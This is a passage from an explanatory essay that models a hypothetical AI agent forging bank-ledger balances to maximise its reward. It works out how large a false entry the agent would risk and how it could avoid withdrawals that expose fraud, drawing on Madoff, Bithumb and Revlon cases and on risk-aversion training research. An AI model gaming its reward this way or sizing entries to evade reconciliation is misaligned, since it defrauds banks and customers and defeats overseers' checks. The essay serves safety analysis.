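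| What happens to the false million | Cash in the ledger | Cash in the vault | Owed to genuine customers | Shortfall if they all withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stays in the account | $51 million | $50 million | $50 million | None |
| A thief withdraws it | $50 million | $49 million | $50 million | $1 million |

The ledger is out by $1,000,000 in both cases, so counting the cash would expose the fraud either way. But if the agent leaves the false million untouched, it makes no withdrawal request of its own, and every genuine customer can still withdraw their full balance.

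How a false balance is discovered depends on where the matching debit went. If the forger took the million from another customer's account, that customer will find it missing when they next check their balance or try to withdraw it.

Real banks lend out most of their deposits, and a large one would hardly notice a $1,000,000 cash shortfall. At such a bank, the agent benefits mainly by avoiding the questions that a large withdrawal would prompt.

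### Madoff: balances that lasted until people wanted them

Bernard Madoff's investment firm in New York is the best-known case of false balances that failed when customers asked for their money. On November 30, 2008, its 4,800 clients' accounts showed a total of $64.8 billion. Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. According to a complaint by the SEC, the US markets regulator, against Madoff's lieutenant Frank DiPascali, the firm spent decades recording trades that never happened. These trades filled millions of pages of confirmations and statements each year.

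The paperwork was convincing because the firm produced all of it. The SEC (2009) accused two programmers of maintaining software that created customers' statements, along with reports designed to mislead investors' representatives and regulators. Hedgeweek reported that the SEC also accused an employee, Eric Lipkin, of falsifying records of investors' holdings and helping to mislead auditors for more than a decade. Madoff kept the firm's financial statements locked up. Even his senior staff thought the advisory business managed between $8 billion and $15 billion, according to the Department of Justice's criminal complaint.

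Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, repeatedly told the SEC from 2000 onwards that Madoff's returns could not be real. The SEC's inspector general later found that its staff had never checked the supposed trades with an independent third party. One such check might have exposed Madoff, as electronic confirmation exposed Wasendorf.

In the first week of December 2008, during the financial crisis, Madoff told a senior employee that clients had asked for about $7 billion and that he was struggling to find it, according to the SEC (2008). In its case against Madoff's brother Peter, the SEC (2012) alleged that Madoff told Peter the firm didn't have enough to pay these clients, and that Madoff planned to give what was left to family and friends. Federal agents arrested Madoff on December 11.

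The $7 billion in withdrawal requests was only about 11% of the recorded balances, but a Ponzi scheme collapses when requests exceed its cash. Earlier withdrawals had not exposed the fraud, because Madoff had paid them with other clients' money. If anything, each payment gave the client another reason to believe the statement.

An imaginary scheme shows how sensitive this is. It has $1 billion in real cash and $10 billion in recorded balances, and takes in $600 million of new money a year. For simplicity, suppose invented profits keep the recorded balances at $10 billion.

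| Share of balances withdrawn each year | Withdrawals | Yearly change in cash | How long the cash lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $500 million | +$100 million | Indefinitely |
| 10% | $1 billion | −$400 million | 2.5 years |
| 20% | $2 billion | −$1.4 billion | About 9 months |

Now suppose that clients normally withdraw 10% a year, but half of the balances belong to clients who never withdraw. The overall rate falls to 5% and the scheme no longer runs out of money. Clients who never withdraw can therefore keep a fraud going even if they had no part in it. A balance maximiser would be an ideal client for a fraudster like Madoff because the rising figure on its statement would satisfy it, at least until other clients' withdrawals reduced that figure to nothing.

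Madoff's case supports the claim that withdrawals expose false balances, but an agent at an ordinary bank shouldn't expect its false balances to last for decades as his did. Madoff was responsible for the records he forged, which disabled most other ways of detecting the fraud, but he couldn't fake withdrawals. At Citigroup, where the record keepers wanted accurate records, an employee found a false credit in 90 minutes without any withdrawal. Avoiding withdrawals therefore helps an agent most when it also controls the ledger and the records that people would check it against. If it has only inserted one false entry into an honest bank's books, reconciliation remains the main way it could be caught.

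### How long frauds last before discovery

The median fraud in ACFE's survey lasted 12 months, and the median loss to the employer was $104,000. A few very large cases raised the average loss to $1,457,000. A third of the frauds were discovered within six months, and 5% lasted more than five years.

These figures cover only frauds that somebody discovered and investigated. The survey asked each examiner to describe the largest case they had worked on between January 2024 and September 2025. A fraud that nobody ever finds can't appear in it, so the real survival probability must be higher than the survey suggests. If a share *u* of all frauds is never discovered, the share that survives to time *t* is

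*u* + (1 − *u*) × *D*(*t*),

where *D*(*t*) is the share of discovered frauds that lasted longer than *t*. Nobody knows *u*, but it makes a large difference.

| Time since the fraud began | If every fraud is found eventually | If a quarter are never found | If half are never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 67% | 75% | 84% |
| 12 months | 44% | 58% | 72% |
| 5 years | 5% | 29% | 53% |

The survey also excludes balance maximisers, because it counts only frauds committed for "personal enrichment". Its closest category is probably financial statement fraud, in which somebody misstates the organisation's own accounts. These frauds typically lasted 24 months, compared with 9 for thefts of cash on hand, which would be consistent with false figures being harder to notice than missing money. But owners and executives are well placed to falsify accounts, and their frauds of all kinds lasted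 23 months, compared with 8 for those of ordinary employees. The gap between financial statement fraud and cash theft may therefore have more to do with who controls the records than with whether any money leaves the organisation.

Twelve months is a poor estimate of how long a false million would last in a bank account. Many workplace frauds consist of repeated thefts, such as a monthly payment to a supplier that doesn't exist, and each theft is another chance for somebody to notice. An agent that makes a single entry and stops creates fewer of these chances. But the mismatch from that entry is still there each time somebody compares the records with the assets, and a bank may do that every day or even every five minutes, which most employers don't.

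## How large a false balance a maximiser would record

An agent that can write to a ledger can credit itself with $1 trillion as easily as with $1,000. The larger entry adds more to the balance if it lasts, but people may be more likely to notice it. How much a balance maximiser would record depends on how fast the risk of detection grows with the size of the entry, and on what else the agent loses if somebody finds it.

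### When discovery removes only the false money

Let *b* be the agent's honest balance, *x* the false amount it adds and *S*(*x*) the survival probability for an amount of that size. If the bank finds the entry, it removes the false money and leaves the rest. The expected balance is then

*b* + *x* × *S*(*x*).

The honest balance is the same whatever the agent does, so it doesn't affect the best *x*. Making the entry 1% larger raises the possible gain by 1% but lowers the chance of keeping it. The agent does best at the size where a 1% increase lowers that chance by 1%.

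Suppose *S* = e^(−*x*/*k*) with *k* = $1,000,000. Every extra $10,000 then cuts the survival probability by about 1%. The best false amount is $1,000,000, because at that point another $10,000 also raises the amount by 1%, which offsets the cut.

| False amount | Survival probability | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 90% | $90,000 |
| $500,000 | 61% | $303,000 |
| $1,000,000 | 37% | $368,000 |
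| $2,000,000 | 14% | $271,000 |
| $10,000,000 | 0.005% | $454 |

At the best size, the bank finds the entry 63% of the time. The agent accepts those odds because it loses nothing if caught. If the bank adds a check that catches half of all false entries, whatever their size, the expected gain falls to $184,000, but the best size is still $1,000,000.

### When the honest balance is at stake too

An owner who discovers a false entry might move all their money to an account that the agent's goal doesn't count. The agent would then lose the honest balance along with the false one, and its expected balance becomes

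(*b* + *x*) × *S*(*x*).

With the same survival formula, the best false amount is *k* − *b*. An agent with $400,000 of honest money would record a false $600,000 instead of $1,000,000. It would have a 55% chance of keeping the whole $1,000,000, for an expected balance of $549,000, which is more than the $400,000 it could have by leaving the ledger alone.

An agent with an honest balance of $1,000,000 or more has no incentive to record a false one. The first false dollar adds about a one-in-a-million risk of losing everything, which at $1,000,000 is an expected loss of about a dollar, as much as the agent gains.

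A check that catches false entries at the same rate regardless of size can now change whether the agent records one. If it catches 30% of them, the $549,000 falls to $384,000, and the agent with $400,000 does better by staying honest. But an agent with only $1,000 of its own has almost nothing to lose and would still record $999,000.

### When a larger entry is always better

Some survival formulas have no best size. Take

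*S* = 1 / (1 + (*x*/*k*)^*a*),

where *a* sets how quickly survival falls for very large entries. Doubling an enormous entry cuts its survival probability to a quarter if *a* is 2, to a half if *a* is 1, and to about 71% if *a* is 0.5. The table shows the expected gain for each, again with *k* = $1,000,000.

| False amount | *a* = 2 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
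| $100 million | $9,999 | $990,000 | $9.1 million |
| $10 billion | $100 | $999,900 | $99 million |
| $92 quadrillion | Less than a cent | Just under $1,000,000 | $304 billion |

If *a* is above 1, the chance of survival eventually falls faster than the entry grows, so there is a best size. If *a* is 1 or less, a larger entry is always better. The expected gain approaches $1,000,000 without reaching it when *a* is exactly 1, and grows without limit when *a* is smaller.

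Even a very good check can fail to give the agent a reason to keep a false balance small. If a daily comparison catches 99% of false entries, whatever their size, the agent's expected gain is 1% of the amount it records. That is $10 billion for a false entry of a trillion dollars and $10,000 for one of a million.

The agent would then keep raising the balance until it reaches the largest number the field can hold. Computers often store money as a whole number of cents in 64 binary digits, one of which gives the sign. The largest balance in this format is 2^63 − 1 cents, or $92,233,720,368,547,758.07.

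Chris Reynolds, a PayPal customer in Pennsylvania, seems to have run into this limit in July 2013. Philadelphia Daily News' *Delco man has colossal credit* (2013) reported that his emailed monthly statement gave a final balance of $92,233,720,368,547,800, which is 2^63 cents to the nearest hundred dollars. ABC News' *PayPal Apologizes for Costly Mistake* (2013) reported a minus sign in front of the figure, which would make it a debt, although reporters called him the richest man in the world. The minus sign also fits the limit, because the lowest number the format can hold is exactly −2^63.

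Wills reported in *PayPal accidentally credits man $92 quadrillion* that Reynolds's balance was $0 when he logged in. The error was apparently in the statement, not the ledger, so an agent whose goal was to increase its ledger balance would have gained nothing from it.

With *a* at 0.5, an agent that entered the largest amount the field can hold would have about a one-in-304,000 chance of keeping the money, and would prefer this to an even chance of keeping $1 million. A bank can prevent such entries by setting a much lower limit. If it capped each credit at $10,000, the same agent could expect to gain at most about $9,100 from a single entry. Citigroup's mistaken $81 trillion credit suggests that some banks' limits are far higher than any customer needs.

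### Time, thresholds and repeated entries

If the risk of discovery builds up daily, the agent has to choose a smaller amount the longer it must wait. Suppose a false balance of *x* dollars survives *T* days with probability e^(−*xT*/*k*), where *k* is $1,000,000. The amount that maximises expected gain is then *k*/*T*, which is $1,000,000 for one day, $100,000 for ten days and about $2,700 for a year. The agent has a 37% chance of keeping the money in each case, so its expected gain over a year is about $1,000. The amount would fall less with time if most of the risk came in the first few days. An agent that counts only its highest balance has little reason to keep the entry small.

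Many banks review entries above some threshold. Suppose a bank catches 1% of false entries up to $10,000 and 95% of larger ones. A false entry of $10,000 has an expected gain of $9,900, but any entry above $198,000 has a higher expected gain, even with a 5% chance of surviving. The threshold alone therefore doesn't stop a maximiser from recording a much larger balance. The bank could instead add another independent reviewer for every tenfold increase in size. If each reviewer catches more than nine in ten of the false entries that reach them, making an entry ten times larger lowers its expected gain.

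The agent might also make several false entries. If the bank finds them independently and removes only the ones it finds, each entry adds its own expected gain, so the total has no natural limit. If finding one leads the bank to find them all, then under the exponential formula ten entries of $100,000 are as likely to survive as one of $1,000,000. A bank can therefore remove the advantage of making more entries by investigating the whole account after it finds the first false one, or by comparing totals.

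### Do people find larger entries sooner?

No published study appears to have measured how the survival of false ledger entries varies with size, so nobody knows which of these formulas is closest to the truth. Size probably matters, partly because auditors sample large balances more heavily and a huge error distorts totals. The Carbanak gang may also have thought so, if Kaspersky was right that it limited its thefts to avoid a full investigation.

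Statistics on discovered frauds can't settle whether larger frauds are easier to find, partly because a fraud that lasts longer has more time to grow. Large frauds could therefore look hard to find even if their size helped expose them. A bank could get better evidence by planting marked test entries of random sizes in a copy of its ledger and recording how long its staff took to notice each one.

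My guess is that a trillion-dollar entry at an ordinary bank rarely lasts a week, so an agent with a long horizon probably has a best size for its false balance. This is much less clear for an agent with a one-hour horizon.

### Crime and tax evasion as gambles

Economists have long treated lawbreaking as a choice of this kind. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than that of anything else they could do with their time. If *Y* is the offender's income including the gain from the offence, *f* the punishment in money terms, *p* the probability of conviction and *U* the value they place on money, the expected utility is

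*p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*).

Becker's formula becomes the balance maximiser's when *Y* is *b* + *x*, the punishment *f* equals the false amount *x*, *p* is the chance of discovery, and every dollar is valued equally. The maximiser is therefore a special case of Becker's offender whose only punishment is losing what it gained. Becker also included prison in *f*, as the sum of the offender's lost earnings and the value they place on their lost freedom, but this doesn't apply to an AI agent.

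Becker also showed that attitudes to risk affect which punishments work. A 10% chance of a $5,000 fine and a 20% chance of a $2,500 fine both cost $500 on average. A risk-averse person, who would give up some expected money for more certainty, fears the $5,000 fine more. Someone who enjoys risk fears the $2,500 fine more, and a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average, is indifferent. If offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy in Becker's model is to catch very few of them and punish those few very heavily, but this would not work on a maximiser that can't pay the fine.

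The closest parallel to choosing the size of a false entry is choosing how much income to hide from the taxman. Sandmo, in *An Evasive Topic*, restates the model that he and Michael Allingham published in 1972. A taxpayer who hides an amount *e* saves tax at the rate *t*, but pays a higher penalty rate *θ* on it if the authorities find out, which happens with probability *p*. Hiding some income pays on average if

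*t* > *p* × *θ*.

Suppose a taxpayer earns $100,000, the tax rate is 30%, hidden income is charged 60% instead if discovered, and the taxpayer thinks the chance of discovery is 40%. The taxpayer then gains six cents on average from each dollar hidden. A risk-neutral taxpayer would hide all $100,000. A risk-averse one who valued every doubling of income equally would hide about $47,000, because each extra dollar of possible loss matters more as the hidden amount grows.

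The chance of discovery in this example doesn't depend on the amount hidden, so only risk aversion restrains the taxpayer. A risk-neutral taxpayer would stop at $100,000 because nobody can hide more income than they earned. If a maximiser's chance of discovery also doesn't depend on the size of the false balance, its only limit is the largest number the balance field can store.

Sandmo considers why more people don't cheat on their taxes, given that tax authorities probably audit well under 10% of them. Taxpayers may overestimate the risk, fear the stigma of discovery or have a bad conscience, which acts like an extra tax on hidden income. A designer could try to give an agent a similar penalty. In the exponential example, if the agent counted each false dollar as a cost of 50 cents, the best false amount would fall from $1,000,000 to about $315,000. At a cost of a dollar or more, the agent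 would record no false balance.

Many taxpayers also have little opportunity to cheat, because their employers report their wages separately. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, half of whom the authorities had randomly chosen for thorough audits. They found almost no evasion on income reported by someone else, but substantial evasion on income people reported themselves. An independent record seems to restrain people whether the sum is large or small, as reconciliation can at a bank.

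### If each extra dollar were worth less

Money loses value for most people as they get more of it, because they buy what they need most first. A balance maximiser values the billionth dollar as much as the first. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) propose that developers train AI systems to value extra resources less the more they have. Their main concern is an AI with harmful goals that might try to seize power. If enormous wealth were worth little more to it than modest wealth, people could pay it to cooperate.

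They suggest the utility function

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−*αw*),

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars and *α* sets how quickly extra dollars lose value. Utility never exceeds 1, however rich the AI becomes. With *α* at 0.01, the AI would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of all the resources in the universe.

Suppose an agent values its recorded balance in this way, faces the exponential survival formula and loses only the false money on discovery. Its best false amount is

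*x* = ln(1 + *αk*) / *α*.

| *α* | Best false amount | Survival probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (every dollar counts equally) | $1,000,000 | 37% |
| 0.000001 | $693,000 | 50% |
| 0.0001 | $46,000 | 95% |
| 0.01 | $921 | 99.9% |

Diminishing value also gives the agent a best size for the false balance where it previously had none. Under the survival formula with *a* at 0.5, an agent with *α* at 0.01 would record about $620 instead of $92 quadrillion.

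This makes the damage far smaller, but the agent still makes a false entry that will almost certainly last. Thornley and MacAskill describe a similar problem with too much risk aversion. An AI that could earn $394 by cooperating, with a 51% chance of being paid, might instead steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. By their formula, it would choose the theft if *α* were above about 0.07.

The agent also needs something to lose. If being discovered meant losing its honest balance too, an agent with *α* at 0.01 would record no false balance once it had $921 of honest money, whereas an agent that values every dollar equally would need $1,000,000. Future wages can count towards the $921, and at the 10% yearly discount rate that Thornley and MacAskill use, a wage of about 25 cents a day would be enough.

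They recommend training AIs to be risk-averse about real resources rather than "points", a score that people control. An AI might learn to be cautious about points while still wanting something else without limit. A recorded balance can be either a real resource or points, depending on whether the agent can spend it. If an agent values every dollar in its balance equally, and knows that each dollar it earns adds a dollar to that balance, it should be risk-neutral about earning money. Training it to be risk-averse about earning would probably have to change how it values the balance. But it might become cautious only about money it earns, and still value the entries it writes itself as much as before.

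### How risk-averse AI models are now

Recent models are closer to risk-neutral than older ones when the stakes are small. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered OpenAI models a choice between a sure number of game tokens and an even chance of 20 or nothing. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at 9.5. The last figure counts as risk-neutral given the spacing of the options. The researchers suspect that newer models simply calculate the expected value. Some, including GPT-5.6 Sol, did so even when the scenario involved legal constraints.

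Four leading models became more cautious as the sums grew. Researchers offered each model an even chance of winning 50% more or 50% less than an average amount, and measured how much of that average it would give up for a guaranteed payment.

| Model | Average of $10 | Average of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
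| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |

This is still mild compared with Thornley and MacAskill's examples. Their least cautious agent, with *α* at 0.000001, would give up about 43% of the $10 million average, but it would still record a false $693,000 in the example above.

The choices were also hypothetical and always had even odds, whereas a false entry may offer a tiny chance of an enormous gain. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict what it does as an agent.

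Developers can train models to be more cautious, though not yet reliably. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-8B on low-stakes gambles and tested it on astronomically large ones. Their best methods raised how often it chose the safe option from 2% to about 70%. The remaining 30% matters a great deal for a maximiser that can type any number, since a single risky choice could lead it to enter the largest balance the field can hold.

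In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to act on a written description of a risk-averse character. Under that description, a model should take a sure $40 over an even chance of $100, but should prefer a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5. Two models from Google's Gemma family learned the character almost as well as if the description were in their prompt, while two Qwen models improved much less. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question designed to test whether it had learned the right degree of caution. In Thornley and MacAskill's example, too much caution makes a small, safe theft attractive.

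All four models also became more inclined to prefer earlier rewards. If that preference carried over to a balance, it could counteract the training, because an agent that needs a false entry to last only a day can risk a much larger one than an agent that needs it to last a year.

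## How wrong entries are reversed

Once somebody notices a false balance, how long it lasts depends mostly on whose cooperation the reversal needs. A bank can correct its own ledger without anyone else's cooperation. If the money has gone to another bank, the first bank has to ask for it back, and sue if the recipient refuses.

| Kind of reversal | Who can order it | Usual speed | What can end it |
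|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting entry | The institution that keeps the ledger | Minutes or hours | The money has left the account |
| Recall between banks | The sending bank asks, and the receiving bank often has to agree | Days or weeks | A deadline, a refusal or an empty account |
| Recovery in court | A judge | Months or years | A legal defence, or a recipient who can't pay |
| Destroying tokens | The issuer | Minutes | The tokens are somewhere the issuer has no power over |
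| Replacing a blockchain's history | Whoever runs most of the computers | Hours or days | Too few of them agree |

### Correcting an entry in one institution's ledger

A correcting entry is the original entry with the debit and the credit swapped, so it takes the same work whatever the amount. If a forger credited Debris Disposal's account with a false $1,000,000 and debited Cash, the bank debits the account and credits Cash. Both entries stay in the history, and the company's balance goes back to $100.

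A reversal works less well if the customer has already spent some of the money. If Debris Disposal had withdrawn $600,000 before the correction, its balance would fall to −$599,900. The bank's books would be right again, but the bank would have exchanged $600,000 in cash for a debt the company may never pay.

At about 7 p.m. on February 6, 2026, the exchange Bithumb began mistakenly paying out 620,000 bitcoin, though it held roughly 42,000. South Korea's central bank later found that Bithumb's fraud detection system had not worked properly and that the exchange learned of the mistake only when an employee looked at a test account, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb Bitcoin Mistaken Payment Incident*. Bithumb took 20 minutes to notice the mistake and another 20 to respond. Bithumb's own account, reported in *Para yerine 620 bin Bitcoin verilmişti*, describes a slightly faster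 response, with trading and withdrawals blocked on 695 customers' accounts within 35 minutes.

By then 86 users had sold 1,788 bitcoin. The other 618,212 were still in the winners' accounts, and Bithumb took them back the same day by changing the figures in its ledger. It could have corrected a far larger mistake in the same way. Bithumb's chief executive, Lee Jae-won, agreed with a member of parliament that the error could in theory have credited 10 million bitcoin, according to Financial News' *‘60 Trillion Won Ghost Coin Scandal’ Exposes Lax Oversight by Financial Regulators* (2026).

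A balance maximiser that had won the promotion and touched nothing would have had its enormous balance for less than five hours.

### What selling did to the false bitcoin

Selling a false balance transfers it to someone who has paid for it. For example, a winner might sell 10 false bitcoin to another customer for 1 billion won.

| Stage | Winner has | Buyer has | Bitcoin missing from Bithumb's wallets |
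|---|---|---|---|
| False credit | 10 bitcoin | 1 billion won | 10 |
| Sale | 1 billion won | 10 bitcoin | 10 |
| Bithumb takes the won from the winner | Nothing | 10 bitcoin | 10 |
| Bithumb buys 10 bitcoin elsewhere | Nothing | 10 bitcoin | 0 |

Before the winner sold the 10 bitcoin, Bithumb could have reversed the error by deleting them. After the sale, deleting them would take them from a buyer who had done nothing wrong, so Bithumb has to find real coins to back them. If the winner's 1 billion won is still in their Bithumb account, Bithumb can use it to buy those coins. If the winner has already sent 300 million won to a bank, Bithumb has to cover that part itself and try to collect it later.

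Bithumb bought bitcoin from other exchanges, including Binance, to close the 1,788-bitcoin gap. It also quickly recovered most of what the sellers had received, because most of the proceeds had not left the exchange. Financial News' *Bithumb mobilizes to recover mistakenly paid Bitcoin* (2026) reports that by 4:30 the next morning only about 125 bitcoin's worth, or roughly 13 billion won, was missing. Dozens of users had withdrawn about 3 billion won of that to their own bank accounts, and users had probably spent the other 10 billion on other cryptocurrencies.

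| Part of the false credit | Bitcoin | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Left in the winners' accounts and removed the same day | 618,212 | 99.7% |
| Sold, but recovered by 4:30 the next morning | about 1,663 | 0.27% |
| Recovered between then and March 10 | about 118 | 0.02% |
| Still missing on March 10 | 7 | 0.001% |

About 7% of the value that winners sold was still missing the next morning, while none of the unsold bitcoin remained in their accounts. Selling evidently helped a little, but those who sold had also reacted fastest. The 3 billion won that reached bank accounts was about 0.005% of the original credit.

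Freezing accounts a few minutes sooner would have significantly reduced the number of coins sold. Until the block, winners sold an average of about 45 bitcoin a minute, worth more than 4 billion won. In October, 임 found that all the main Korean exchanges reconciled every five minutes or less, which should shorten the time before a block.

Bithumb's correction also did not reverse the losses of customers who had traded in the meantime. The winners' sales pushed the price on the exchange from about 98 million won to 81 million. Other customers sold in a panic, had standing orders that sold automatically, or lost bitcoin they had pledged for loans. The central bank put their losses at about 1 billion won. Bithumb had paid users about 2.5 billion won in compensation by June (Lee, 2026, *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*).

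### Four lawsuits over the last seven bitcoin

In March, Bithumb sued four users who had sold their coins and refused to return the money. It relied on the unjust enrichment rule in Article 741 of South Korea's Civil Act, which requires anyone who gains from another person's property without a legal basis, and causes that person a loss, to return the gain. The claimant doesn't have to show that the recipient acted dishonestly.

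Bithumb had an unusually easy case because it had advertised prizes of 2,000 to 50,000 won, so nobody could plausibly think they had won thousands of bitcoin. A lawyer quoted in *빗썸, 비트코인 오지급 반환소송 3연승…남은 5억원 소송도 주목* (홍, 2026) expected Bithumb to win for that reason. *빗썸 5억원 손배소 내년 1월 속행⋯오지급 반환소송도 마지막 1심 선고* (박, 2026) describes where the four cases stood at the end of November.

| Claim | First ruling | Status |
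|---|---|---|
| About 5 million won | August 26, for Bithumb | Final since September |
| About 194 million won | August 27, for Bithumb | Final since September |
| About 14.8 million won | October 28, for Bithumb | Final since November 25 |
| About 430 million won | Due on January 19, 2027 | Hearings ended on November 24 |

Earlier reports put the largest claim at about 500 million won, and Bithumb applied to change that claim on November 4. The ledger correction took an evening, but even the quickest of these cases took more than five months to reach a first ruling.

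The head of the Financial Supervisory Service, which inspects South Korea's financial firms, said in February that winners should in principle return the bitcoin itself. Someone who sold one bitcoin for 81 million won during the crash, and had to buy one back at 98 million to return it, would lose 17 million won.

Criminal punishment is less certain. In 2021, South Korea's Supreme Court acquitted a man who had moved 1.4 billion won worth of mistakenly sent bitcoin to another of his accounts. Using money from a mistaken bank deposit can be embezzlement, but the court held that cryptocurrency is not "property" in the sense the offence requires. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Was there even a crime here?* (2026) contrasts this with a 2018 mistake in which Samsung Securities meant to pay its employee shareholders 1,000 won per share but gave them 1,000 shares instead. Courts later convicted seven who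 sold the non-existent shares and gave them fines and suspended prison sentences. Both prosecutions were for moving or selling the windfall.

### Bithumb's own penalty

Regulators have not yet decided how to punish Bithumb for the payout. The Financial Supervisory Service began an on-site inspection on February 10 and returned in July to see whether Bithumb had improved its reconciliation. By early August it had sent Bithumb its findings and the legal grounds for a penalty, according to 김 (2026), in *[단독] 빗썸·국민은행 1년 더 간다*.

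In September, the country's anti-money-laundering agency told members of its sanctions committee that it was postponing their meetings. Some members expected no decisions until 2027, according to 홍 (2026) in *FIU 제재심 멈췄다…가상자산 거래소 '사업자 갱신' 해 넘기나*, and Bithumb's payout was among the cases waiting. An agency official said the process was going ahead normally. At the end of October, regulators had still not decided the penalty. 정, in *빗썸, '유령코인' 악몽에 해킹까지…당국 제재·IPO 리스크 확산*, expected them to rely on the law that protects cryptocurrency users, because Bithumb's ledger had not matched its holdings.

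In March, Bithumb received a fine of 36.8 billion won and a six-month partial suspension over a separate matter. 동아일보's *빗썸 특금법 위반으로 과태료 368억원, 일부 영업정지 6개월 중징계* (2026) attributes both penalties to 6.65 million breaches of anti-money-laundering rules that inspectors had found in 2025. A court has put the suspension on hold while Bithumb challenges it.

The government also wants exchanges to pay for users' losses from such errors regardless of fault, according to the Financial Services Commission's *FSC Holds Meeting to Review Situations over Bithumb's Erroneous Payouts* (2026). That would give exchanges a stronger reason to prevent mistakes. The liability would mostly concern balances that people had spent or traded.

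### Asking another bank to send money back

Bithumb could correct nearly everything alone because the winners' accounts were in its own ledger. When a payment has gone to another bank, the sending bank can't change the ledger that now holds the balance. It can send a recall, a request to return the money, under rules that differ between payment systems.

In the US system for ordinary electronic transfers such as wages and bills, the sender has five banking days to reverse a payment that was a duplicate, went to the wrong person or had the wrong amount. The receiving bank can refuse if the account no longer has enough money. For euro transfers, the sending bank has 10 working days to recall a duplicate or a payment caused by a technical fault, and 13 months for fraud. The recipient's bank then has 15 working days to answer, and in some countries it needs the recipient's permission before it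 takes the money back.

Large US payments usually go by wire, where finality matters most. Once the recipient's bank has accepted a wire, the sender can't cancel it without that bank's agreement. This finality attracts thieves, and it can hurt a bank that makes an honest mistake as badly as it hurts a victim of theft.

### Citibank and Revlon's lenders

On August 11, 2020, Citibank, which handled payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. To keep the principal inside the bank, staff had to fill in three fields in the bank's loan software, but they misread the settings and filled in only one. Three people approved the payment. Citibank also sent the lenders about $894 million of its own money, which was everything Revlon still owed them.

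Citibank noticed the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned it, but the managers of funds that had received about $500 million refused, and Citibank sued.

The recipient of a mistaken payment ordinarily has to return it. New York law makes an exception called discharge for value. A creditor that is mistakenly paid money it is owed may keep the money and treat the debt as paid, provided it didn't know about the mistake and did nothing to cause it. The exception lets creditors rely on the payments they receive.

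In February 2021, Judge Jesse Furman ruled for the lenders. They had received what Revlon owed them, to the cent, and he found they had reasonably believed Revlon was repaying its loan early. An early repayment must have seemed more likely to them than one of the world's largest banks sending nearly $900 million by accident.

An appeals court overturned this in September 2022. It held that the exception covers only debts that are already due, and Revlon's loan wasn't due until 2023. It also held that the lenders had seen enough warning signs that they should have asked about the payment. Revlon had not given the notice that an early repayment required, it was in serious financial trouble, and its debt was trading far below face value.

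| Date | Would the lenders keep the $500 million? |
|---|---|
| August 2020 | Unclear, as Citibank had asked for it back |
| February 2021 | Yes, subject to appeal |
| September 2022 | No |

It therefore took 25 months to establish that the payment could be reversed. By then Revlon had filed for bankruptcy, so if the lenders had won, Citibank would have had to try to collect from a bankrupt company. Many loan contracts now explicitly require lenders to return mistaken payments, which removes most of the doubt for those loans.

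During the appeal, a court order stopped the lenders from moving the disputed money. The order protected Citibank but, like a hold on a bank account, did not lower the recorded balances. An agent that wanted a high balance in 2021 would therefore have been satisfied whichever side was right about the law.

The agent could rarely use the lenders' defence, however, because a forger isn't owed the money as the lenders were. The lenders' balances were also genuine, whereas a bank can correct a false credit in its own ledger without going to court.

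Another defence favours people who have spent the money. In *Lipkin Gorman v Karpnale* (1991), the House of Lords accepted that someone who receives money in good faith, and changes their position because of it, may not have to repay all of it. Someone who honestly believes an unexpected £10,000 in their account is theirs, and spends £4,000 on a holiday they would not otherwise have taken, might have to return only £6,000. A recipient who leaves the money alone cannot use this defence.

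Waiting also does little to protect a false balance. English law usually gives a claimant six years to sue over a mistaken payment, but that period begins only when the claimant discovers the mistake or could reasonably have discovered it. A false balance that stays hidden for a decade may therefore be as open to challenge as a new one.

### Paxos: $300 trillion for 22 minutes

A token issuer can often reverse its own mistakes on a blockchain about as easily as a bank can in its ledger. The US company Paxos issues PYUSD, PayPal's digital dollar, and promises to redeem each token for a dollar. On October 15, 2025, when about 2.6 billion PYUSD existed, Paxos created 300 trillion more by mistake. At face value, that was more than twice the yearly output of the world economy.

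Paxos destroyed the 300 trillion PYUSD tokens 22 minutes after creating them. It blamed an internal technical error and said customers' money was safe. It then created 300 million tokens, presumably the amount it had intended. The first amount was a million times larger, and PYUSD has six decimal places, so somebody may have applied the decimals twice.

The program that controls PYUSD lets Paxos add tokens to its own wallet and remove them from it. The 300 trillion tokens never left that wallet, so Paxos could remove them without anyone else's agreement. Aave, a lending service that accepted PYUSD, froze trading in it as a precaution. The blockchain still records both the addition and the removal, so anyone can see that Paxos's wallet once held $300 trillion.

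If Paxos had sent the tokens to a customer, it could still have frozen the customer's address and then erased the tokens there, because PYUSD's program allows both. Tether has a similar power over its own digital dollar. Circle, which issues USDC, can block an address from sending or receiving tokens, but USDC's program gives it no way to erase the tokens already there. Blocking is nearly as bad as erasing for a thief, but it would not reduce a balance maximiser's balance.

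The reversal took twenty-two minutes, which was fast enough only because nobody was trying to sell. Hyperbridge's attacker created and sold a billion tokens in a single transaction, so nobody could destroy them before the sale.

### The 184 billion bitcoin of August 2010

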